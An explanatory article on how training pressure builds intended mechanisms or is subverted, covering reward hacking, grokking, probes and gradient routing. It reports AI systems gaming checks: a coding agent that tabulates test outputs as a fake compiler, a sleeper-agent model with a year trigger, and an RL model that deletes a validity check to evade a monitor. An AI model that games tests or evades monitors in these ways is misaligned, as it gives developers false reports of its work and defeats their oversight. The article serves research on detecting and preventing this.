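# When training pressure builds the intended structure and when it subverts it

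## Training signals, intended structure and how to tell them apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers choose a supervision signal (labels, scores or losses that rate the outputs), and an automatic training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve those ratings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the consequence: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

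The training signal nearly always only approximates what the developers want. For example, they may want working software, while the signal is whether the software passes a list of tests. Training pressure is the signal's cumulative effect on the weights over many updates. It may build the intended structure, the internal mechanism or disposition the developers had in mind. It may also lead to subversion, which means that the network satisfies the signal without that structure. The term doesn't imply intent, since even a network with two weights can subvert a signal in this sense.

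### How a signal changes the weights

Most training uses gradient descent. A loss function gives each output a number, lower for better outputs. Calculus supplies a slope for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the update moves each weight a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the list of slopes.

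A network that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ can fit its training data in several ways. Here $x_1$ measures something the designers care about, such as the shape of a cow in a photograph, and $x_2$ measures something that merely accompanies it, such as grass. In every training photograph both features equal 2 and the right answer is 6. With both weights at 0, the squared error is 36 and its slope with respect to each weight is −24, so a gradient descent step of size 0.05 raises each weight to 1.2 and reduces the error to 1.44. With further steps, both weights settle at 1.5. The pairs (3, 0), which uses only the cow, and (0, 3), which uses only the grass, fit the training data equally well. For a photograph of a cow on a beach, with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, the cow-only weights predict 6, the grass-only weights 0 and the mixed weights 3. The training loss is the same for all three, and gradient descent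 reached the mixed weights because it started from zero.

This procedure needs a loss with slopes, and a test suite has none. A program passes or fails, and no calculus runs from the verdict back to the weights. Reinforcement learning gets round the problem. The model, which this literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, samples an output; a scorer returns a number, the reward; and the update makes that output more or less probable accordingly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces the update to a form that amounts to this:

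$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes output $y$ more likely after prompt $x$. The factor $\Psi$ is a single number, often the reward minus the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. Training makes the output more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The scorer enters only as that multiplier because $R$ doesn't depend on the weights. Expected reward is the sum of $\pi(y)R(y)$ over all possible outputs, so taking its gradient means differentiating $\pi$ but not $R$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the model's own samples.

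Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already sometimes produces, and it strengthens whatever accompanies a high-scoring output, useful or not. A toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates both effects. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but a second trait correlated with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, it could not change.

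The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more broadly that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake. The first claim nearly restates the formula above, while the second is an empirical prediction about what large models learn.

### Equal scores, different solutions

Suppose a model must write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the reward is the share of three visible tests that the function passes: 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). A function that uses the calendar's rule, divisible by 4 except for century years not divisible by 400, passes every test. So do a function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 and one that answers yes only for 2000 and 2024. All three functions earn full reward, so an update based on that reward cannot favour the one that uses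 the calendar's rule.

The same ambiguity exists inside the model. As long as the tests are thorough, a model that works out what a task requires may write the same code as one that reads the tests and aims to satisfy them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects among motivations, stresses that motivations that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

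Training can produce the intended mechanism, where the model understands the task and writes the calendar's rule. It can also produce a substitute, a different mechanism that scores equally well, such as the list. When the signal was supposed to remove an unwanted property, training can produce concealment, where the property remains and only its visible sign disappears. Suppose the developers penalize any program that contains a test's year as a literal number. The model might stop special-casing the tests, or it might keep special-casing them through arithmetic that yields 2000 and 2024 without either numeral appearing. The penalty would be zero in both cases.

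Such substitutes occur in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests and kept back hidden tests that combined the same features. On the task of building a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent ranked candidates by visible score, so it kept the fake. No weights changed in that experiment, but reinforcement learning would also have favored the fake. If those two programs were its only samples, the average visible score would be 75%, so the fake would get a multiplier of +0.22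 and the real compiler −0.22.

The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* takes the usual wording from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes two ways for a score to mislead. In overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at what is measured, but the measure doesn't quite match the intended goal. For example, a chatbot learns to write long, confident answers because they score well. The leap-year list is a case of overfitting. Adding tests only sometimes helps. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened by 25 points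 on the compiler task.

Developers often fit a brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, explains that a policy which maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and that training therefore typically subtracts a KL penalty, a cost on how far the model's output probabilities move from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

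$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the reference model gave an output a probability of 0.001 and the trained model gives it 0.5, the logarithm of their ratio is about 6.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.62 from the reward each time that output appears. Doubling a probability from 0.25 to 0.5 subtracts only 0.07. The penalty therefore discourages behaviour that was rare in the reference model, whether it is an exploit or a real discovery, and regardless of the mechanism behind it. Some recent projects leave the penalty out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

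The source of the outputs a model learns from also matters. In on-policy training, the model learns from outputs it has just generated, so if it finds an exploit that scores well, that exploit will appear more often in the next batch. In off-policy training, the model learns from a fixed set of outputs produced beforehand, so an exploit absent from that set is never rewarded.

### Reading a network's activations

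Researchers cannot use output scores to distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs, so they also examine the network's internals. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, such as lies and honest answers, and fit a direction $w$ such that the product $w\cdot h$ tends to be high for activations $h$ from examples with the property and low for the others. A product above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

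Suppose a probe is tested on 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and it flags 80 of the lies and 5 of the honest answers. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. If only one answer in a thousand is a lie, a probe with these rates raises about 60 false alarms for every lie it catches. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also raises more false alarms. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

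Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden, dangerous policy when the year was 2024. To build a probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues took the model's average activation after a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes, and subtracted the average when it was answered no. The probe detected the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although the data used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But they built the probe after training ended, so no training pressure had acted on its output.

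A high probe score also needs a baseline. A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its score from the first. They learn very little from a probe that reaches 95% on the real labels if the second reaches 90% on random ones.

### Tests that separate the outcomes

One test is to try new kinds of input on which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) with models that learned to navigate city streets by compass directions and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step in the new format from 80.8% to 91.8%. Training models to imitate fixed example answers cut it to 1.3%, though it improved performance in the old format. Those models had learned something closer to a lookup table than to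 navigation. But what a test reveals depends heavily on the input. In the leap-year case, 1900 exposes the "divisible by 4" rule but not the two-entry list, which correctly answers no, while 1996 exposes the list but not the rule. The sleeper agent would pass any number of behavioural tests that never mention 2024.

Interventions on the internals ask whether the network uses what a probe can read. This needs a separate test because, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, probing measures the availability of information and not its causal use. A network may compute a property early on and never consult it again. To check, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activations,

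$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and see whether behaviour changes. Or they can patch: run the network on an input that has the property, copy the part of the activation that lies along $w$, and insert it during a run on an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the network uses that direction. Barez and colleagues list the gaps. After a deletion, unchanged behaviour proves little, because the network may store the same information elsewhere, and changed behaviour may reflect damage to some neighbouring concept. Patching depends on picking the right layer and position in the text.

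Checking for concealment requires a new probe, fitted after training. Suppose developers train a model until an old probe no longer detects dishonesty. The model may have become honest, or the information may have moved to a direction that the old probe does not read. The directions that represent features can rotate during ordinary further training, even without pressure on the probe. So researchers gather new labelled examples from the trained model and fit a new probe to them. If it detects dishonesty, the property has survived. If it finds nothing, the property may still be present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe's failure is poor evidence of absence. The information may be too tangled for a simple probe to read, and a more complex probe risks inferring features that the network does not itself use, according to a passage quoted in *Probing Classifiers*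 (2021).

That leaves the held-out test, which developers keep out of training so that it stays informative. Hidden unit tests are the standard example in coding. They exposed the fake compiler at once, but they are less good at explaining why a program failed. Outright fakes were rare in *SpecBench*; more often, an agent wrote separate pieces that each worked but did not fit together. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task), since a programmer who honestly forgot about century years would show the same pattern. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code caught clear-cut cheating very well, and that hidden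 tests added little. A held-out test also becomes less informative once developers use its results to choose between models, because they are then optimizing for it too.

### Four conditions that vary between cases

Differences between training set-ups could plausibly determine whether training produces the intended mechanism, a substitute or concealment. One difference is how often the training signal rewards the wrong thing, and whether its errors are random or follow a pattern that a network could learn. Another is how much of the network's capacity each solution needs. Penalties on large weights or a narrow representation limit that capacity, which can favour a general rule over memorising, or the reverse.

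Training signals also differ in whether they score final outputs, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or its activations, for instance through a lie detector. Many safety researchers think that training should not target a model's internals. Training also varies in how strongly it searches for high-scoring solutions. More updates and on-policy sampling strengthen the search, while a KL penalty limits it.

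## Modular addition: a cost on weights favours a general rule

Researchers have studied the effect of a penalty on large weights most closely in a small arithmetic task, addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A network trained on some of these pairs can get their answers right by memorising them or by learning to add, and testing it on the rest shows which it has done.

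In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network can fit its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. They trained small transformers (the design behind today's language models), with about 400,000 weights, on part of the table for an operation such as modular addition or division. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their most dramatic run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance for 100,000 updates and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

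The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which penalises large weights. This makes it a form of capacity pressure, meaning anything that penalises the network for using a particular solution.

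### The rule inside the network

High accuracy on unseen pairs suggests that the network has learned to add, but it doesn't reveal how. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked that out from the weights. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It memorised them quickly and began to answer the rest correctly after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

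1. The input layer turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this at five main frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle layers combine the two points into a single point at the angle $w_k(a+b)$, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The new cosine, for instance, is the product of the two old cosines minus the product of the two old sines. This amounts to rotating by $a$ and then by $b$.
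3. The output layer gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, that is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. The highest logit wins.

For 100 + 50, the candidate 37 differs from the sum by 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. All five cosines are therefore 1, and with equal weights the score is 5. The candidate 45 is eight more than 37, and at frequency 14 eight steps come to almost a whole number of turns, so its cosine there is 0.998, nearly a tie. But its cosine at frequency 35 is −0.99, and its total is only about 1.4. With only one frequency, near-ties like this one would remain.

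Nanda and colleagues then checked that the network uses this algorithm. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also tested the network's neurons, where the algorithm occupies ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Removing the directions might have raised the loss by damaging some neighbouring computation, but the network also does better with only those ten, so it is very probably using them.

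Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. The network only memorised until epoch 1,400. The adding mechanism then grew steadily until epoch 9,400, although performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. When they trained without weight decay, the mechanism didn't form. These measurements rely on hindsight, though, and Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier snapshots.

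### Why the rule costs less

A network with perfect training accuracy might seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found one in the full loss:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term falls as the correct answer's logit rises further above the others, even when every answer is already correct. The second is the weight decay penalty, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. Larger logits usually need larger weights, so lowering the first term usually raises the second. Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both answer the training examples correctly. If one produces a larger logit per unit of weight norm, training can lower the total loss by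 strengthening it and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues call this ratio the circuit's efficiency.

On their account, grokking happens when the general rule is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn. To check this, they simulated training with two ready-made circuits. The delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed, and test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient.

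The general rule is more efficient only if there is enough data. Memorising needs more weight for nearly every new example, while the rule for addition already covers new examples. As an illustration, let memorising cost one unit per example and the rule a fixed 2,000 units. With 500 examples, memorising costs 500 units and is the cheaper solution. With 3,800 examples, roughly what Nanda and colleagues used, it costs 3,800 and the rule is cheaper. The costs cross at 2,000 examples. In general, if memorising costs $m$ per example and the rule costs $g$, the critical dataset size satisfies

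$$\alpha\, m\, D_{\text{crit}} = \alpha\, g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g}{m}$$

The decay strength $\alpha$ cancels out. Stronger decay may bring the switch forward, but it shouldn't change which solution is cheaper.

Varma and colleagues tested the argument on addition modulo 113. To measure the weight norm that memorising alone requires, they trained networks on random labels, which contain no rule to find. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in these networks, but stayed flat in networks that used almost only the trigonometric rule. Results varied a lot between runs, and the memorising networks with the smallest norms needed less than some of the rule-based ones.

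Varma and colleagues also ran the process in reverse. They trained networks on the whole table until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset of the same examples. The rule still fitted every example in the subset, but below a certain subset size the networks went back to memorising, and accuracy on the full table fell to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking. The threshold was almost identical across decay strengths, as expected given that $\alpha$ cancels.

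Varma and colleagues also looked for networks stuck between the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. Another run, with 1,532 examples, stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before it reached 100%. So a network trained on a dataset above the critical size can still fail to learn the rule in any ordinary length of training. The critical size is also not a single number. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples and networks that had first learned the rule and were then trained on 800 to 1,000 could both end up at 70% accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified.

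### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection is that Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the million-update run of their original discovery, yet the network still generalised. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself exerts a weaker pressure towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue instead that grokking occurs when a network first fits the training set by recombining the features it started with, which hardly change ("lazy" training), and only later learns useful new features ("rich" training). Their two-layer network grokked addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and its weight norm rose throughout. They also eliminated the delay in Nanda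 and colleagues' transformer by scaling down its output, which speeds up feature learning.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure of so many networks to grok without weight decay to rounding. After memorising, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes no answers. Eventually the wrong answers' terms become so small beside the right answer's that the computer rounds them away. The loss is then exactly zero, and the training signal that would have built the rule disappears. When the researchers replaced the step that converts logits to probabilities with a version less prone to this rounding, networks grokked without any regularisation, again with rising norms. In the standard experiments, weight decay therefore also helps by preventing this rounding problem.

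Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute the link to weight decay. They trained a student network on addition modulo 107 to match the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked addition modulo 113. Without weight decay, the student generalised from only 20% of the addition table, which is too little for ordinary training. This is good evidence that weight decay isn't necessary, but weaker evidence against the efficiency argument, because the teacher's probabilities contain more information than the answers alone and could convey part of the rule directly.

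The lazy-to-rich account explains the delay well, but it has more trouble with ungrokking, where networks abandon features they have already learned. A 2026 theory connects it with weight decay. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, show that with decay a network never fits its training targets exactly, even when every answer is right. In a simple two-layer network trained on squared error, the share of each component of the target that remains unfitted is about

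$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $\Lambda$ measures how easily weight updates can move the output along that component. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a component with $\Lambda = 0.02$ is half missing, while one with $\Lambda = 1.98$ is 99% complete. The leftover error keeps pushing the network to develop the features it lacks. The theory predicts a wait inversely proportional to the learning rate times the decay, and Pracher and colleagues found that pattern across thousands of trained networks. The figures in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) roughly agree: networks learning addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 updates at a decay of 1.0 and 98,000 at 0.1, and never grokked at zero. But the timing can't settle the matter, since Pracher and colleagues note that models with fixed features can show the same pattern.

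Too much weight decay can stop a model from learning the rule. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a 12,000-weight model learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without decay, 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1.0. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows how a penalty can work against the intended solution. In its model, one feature always gives the right answer and hundreds of others are noise. If the reliable feature has strength $\varepsilon$, the penalty for using it is proportional to $\lambda/\varepsilon$, so a faint feature is heavily penalised however reliable it is. At a strength of 0.01, a decay of 0.001 was enough to stop the model from learning the feature. With no decay, the model generalised after a delay.

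So the efficiency account has survived in a narrower form. Grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. Where there is decay, the ungrokking experiments remain strong evidence that which solution lasts depends on the relative weight norm each one needs. Decay may also help to preserve a learned rule. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without decay generalised and later lost the ability, while an otherwise identical one with slight decay kept it.

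### Larger models

It is much less clear how far any of this applies to large language models. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp switch only when a task has one solution that is learned quickly but needs large weights, another that is learned slowly but needs smaller ones, and no solutions in between. A language model learns spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, probably at many different speeds and with different demands on weight size. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, but Varma and colleagues note that this took very large starting weights.

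The trade-off between memorising and generalising also appears at larger scales. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until they were full, at about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 675 megabytes for the largest model. Beyond that point, they memorised less as they began to generalise. The pressure came from limited storage, not from a penalty on large weights.

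Even in small models, limited storage doesn't fully explain why a model learns the general rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and found that some with ample room to memorise the training set generalised immediately. A delay before generalising appeared at around the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, observed a similar delay for five grammatical patterns, with models handling phrases from their recent training text correctly before they handled new ones. That result leaves open whether a cost on weights caused the delay.

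Modular addition was a favourable case for training. Every label was correct, so the rule fitted all of the data, which it could not have done with noisy labels. With enough examples, the rule also needed smaller weights than memorising did. Capacity pressure is less helpful when the way to satisfy a signal with the least capacity is an unwanted one, such as hiding information in a representation under a tight constraint. Even in modular addition, removing correct examples was enough to make networks that could already add go back to memorising.

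## Gradient routing: rough labels decide where a capability is stored

Gradient routing lets developers choose which weights can learn from which examples, whereas weight decay treats every weight the same way regardless of the example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way to gather an unwanted capability in one region of a network, so that developers can delete that region after training and keep the rest.

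The network computes its output as usual. Each example's label selects a mask $m$, a list of numbers (usually 0s and 1s) with one entry for each activation in a chosen layer. The layer then passes on

$$\tilde a = m\odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where $a$ is the layer's activations and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, leaves a value unchanged but makes the calculus treat it as a constant. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the output doesn't change. But the slope of $\tilde a$ with respect to $a$ is $m$, so where $m$ is 0, no correction flows back to the weights that produced that activation.

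Suppose a network predicts $w_k x + w_r x$, and the developers will keep $w_k$ and delete $w_r$. Let $x$ be 2, the right answer 6, the step size 0.05 and both weights 0. On a labelled example, the mask is 0 for $w_k$ and 1 for $w_r$. As in the cow-and-grass example, one step raises $w_r$ to 1.2, but $w_k$ stays at 0, so the prediction becomes 2.4. On a similar but unlabelled example, the mask is 1 for both. The error has shrunk from 6 to 3.6, so both weights rise by only 0.72. Without the labelled example, $w_k$ would have risen by 1.2. After many labelled examples, $w_r$ would be close to 3, and an unlabelled one would barely change $w_k$. Deleting $w_r$ would then return the prediction to nearly 0.

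### Small-scale experiments

In an image experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained one network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and a decoder to redraw the digits from those numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and 5–9 to the bottom 16. A separate decoder, given only the bottom 16 numbers, redrew 5–9 with an average error of 0.08 per pixel. For 0–4 the error was 0.32, and the decoder drew nearly the same image every time.

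This split also needed a penalty on large values in the 32 numbers, to limit how much information they could hold. With the penalty but no routing, both errors were 0.13. With routing but no penalty, they were 0.08 and 0.09 when each group of digits had its own main decoder. Digits share many features, and without the penalty, even a network trained only on 5–9 kept enough information to redraw 0–4 well.

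For language, the researchers trained a 28-million-weight model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed the gradients from words typical of those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this removed more of the knowledge than data filtering (training from scratch without the labelled stories). When all the tree stories were labelled, filtering was more robust. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories. The masks did more than control where knowledge was stored. For the words most typical of tree stories, the original neurons had a mask value of −0.75, which trained them to predict those words worse.

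The damage to general ability was clearer in a larger model, with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little further training repaired most of the general damage. After they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

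In the reinforcement learning experiment, an agent on a 5×5 grid was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward procedure could identify only some of these squares, and the agent's input showed which ones. An ordinary reward gave −1 for reaching an identifiable ghost and +1 for reaching a diamond or any other ghost, so the agent learned to avoid identifiable ghosts and head for nearby unidentifiable ones. With routing, an episode that ended on an identifiable diamond or ghost updated only the module assigned to that kind of square, and all other episodes updated the whole network. Cloud and colleagues then used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares identifiable, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

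### Absorption

Gradient routing worked with few labels in both the grid and the tree-story experiments. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which labelled examples build features in the chosen region, those features also help predict related unlabelled examples, and the rest of the network then has less error to learn from. If they are right, labels need to cover only enough of a capability for the region to start learning it.

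Several results support the idea. When Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one activation, words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also became closely associated with that activation. In the virology experiment, leaving the 20 routed words out of the test reduced the lasting rise in loss only from 0.18 to 0.17. Cloud and colleagues also tried an older design, in which labelled tree stories used one module and all other text used another. The tree module was not used to predict unlabelled tree stories, so it could not reduce the error on them, and deleting it removed the capability only when every tree story was labelled.

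*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) measured how much of the capability is learned outside the region meant to hold it. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all gradients normally. On examples labelled as containing the capability, it then sets to zero the gradients of the weights that will be kept when the region is removed. This leaks less than masking activations does. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. On text confidently judged harmless, the method switches the region off so that the kept weights learn to work without it.

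They trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After the deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the kept weights. Leakage stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though they tested only models with 8 to 64 million weights.

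With unlabelled text, Spanish produced larger relative updates in the region than in the kept weights, as absorption predicts. But the kept weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage.

### Wrong labels, relearning and compute

A harder test used Wikipedia, where an automatic classifier assigned one topic to each article and a lot of biology appears in articles labelled with other topics. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The first three columns below show how much less compute, as a share of the total, an ordinary model would need to match each result. High figures are good for biology and bad elsewhere,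 and a negative figure means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

Filtering improves performance on general topics because the saved compute goes to more general text. The last column shows how many training steps on biology text were needed to return each model to the ordinary model's level. After a standard unlearning method was applied to a normally trained model, this took only 50 steps. Routing made biology about as hard to relearn as never training on the labelled articles, and it preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It removed only slightly more biology than the filters, and it reduced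 performance on general topics by the equivalent of about 5–6% of training compute.

The region was also so small that the network learned little biology even before the deletion. An ordinary model could have matched its knowledge of biology with 85% less compute, which is a problem for developers who want to offer the full model to trusted users. With a larger region and looser masking, an ordinary model could have matched the network with 30% less compute before the deletion and 88% less after it.

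Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, marking harmless text for removal. In the two-language task, Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. Unless the labels caught every Spanish story, routing nearly always removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it usually also left the model somewhat worse at English.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a related method to models with up to 5 billion weights, using separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, one training run closely matched separate models trained on filtered data at every size, although they trained the two largest sizes only once. They then trained a 400-million-weight model with half the labels removed at random. With its modules deleted, it performed on the four subjects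 like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on data filtered with the same labels. General performance was slightly lower with routing, at 96% against 99% with filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute routing's more thorough removal to absorption but say that they haven't tested this directly.

### Why there is little to game

In the language experiments, developers attach the labels to fixed text before training, so nothing the network does can change them. In reinforcement learning, a monitor may label the model's own outputs, and a model could learn to evade it. But routing does not reward evasion. The reinforcement learning update becomes

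$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\; m\odot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

and the label changes only $m$, which selects the weights to update. A penalty would change $\Psi$, which depends on the reward. Suppose two ways of cheating each earn 1 and the monitor detects only one of them. A penalty of 2 reduces the detected one to −1, and training then favours the other. With routing, both still earn 1. The same reasoning lies behind a proposal to route interpretability-based rewards only to a model's "desires".

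*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on a model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned its own copy of the test along with its answer. The monitor detected only responses that replaced the test with one that always passes. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test this way, but in about 26% of responses it deleted the check that each number is used exactly once, and the monitor would have passed all of these responses.

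Ward and colleagues tested routing by adding two small sets of weights to a frozen model and letting detected cheating update only the set they would later delete. Before the deletion, the model cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of responses. Afterwards it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning began, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems in a version where cheating was impossible. When they deleted the same set of weights after training without routing, the model cheated in about 22% of responses.

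Routing can accidentally act as a reward signal. Detected cheating updated only half of the added weights, so training would have reinforced it more weakly than undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues doubled the size of those updates to compensate.

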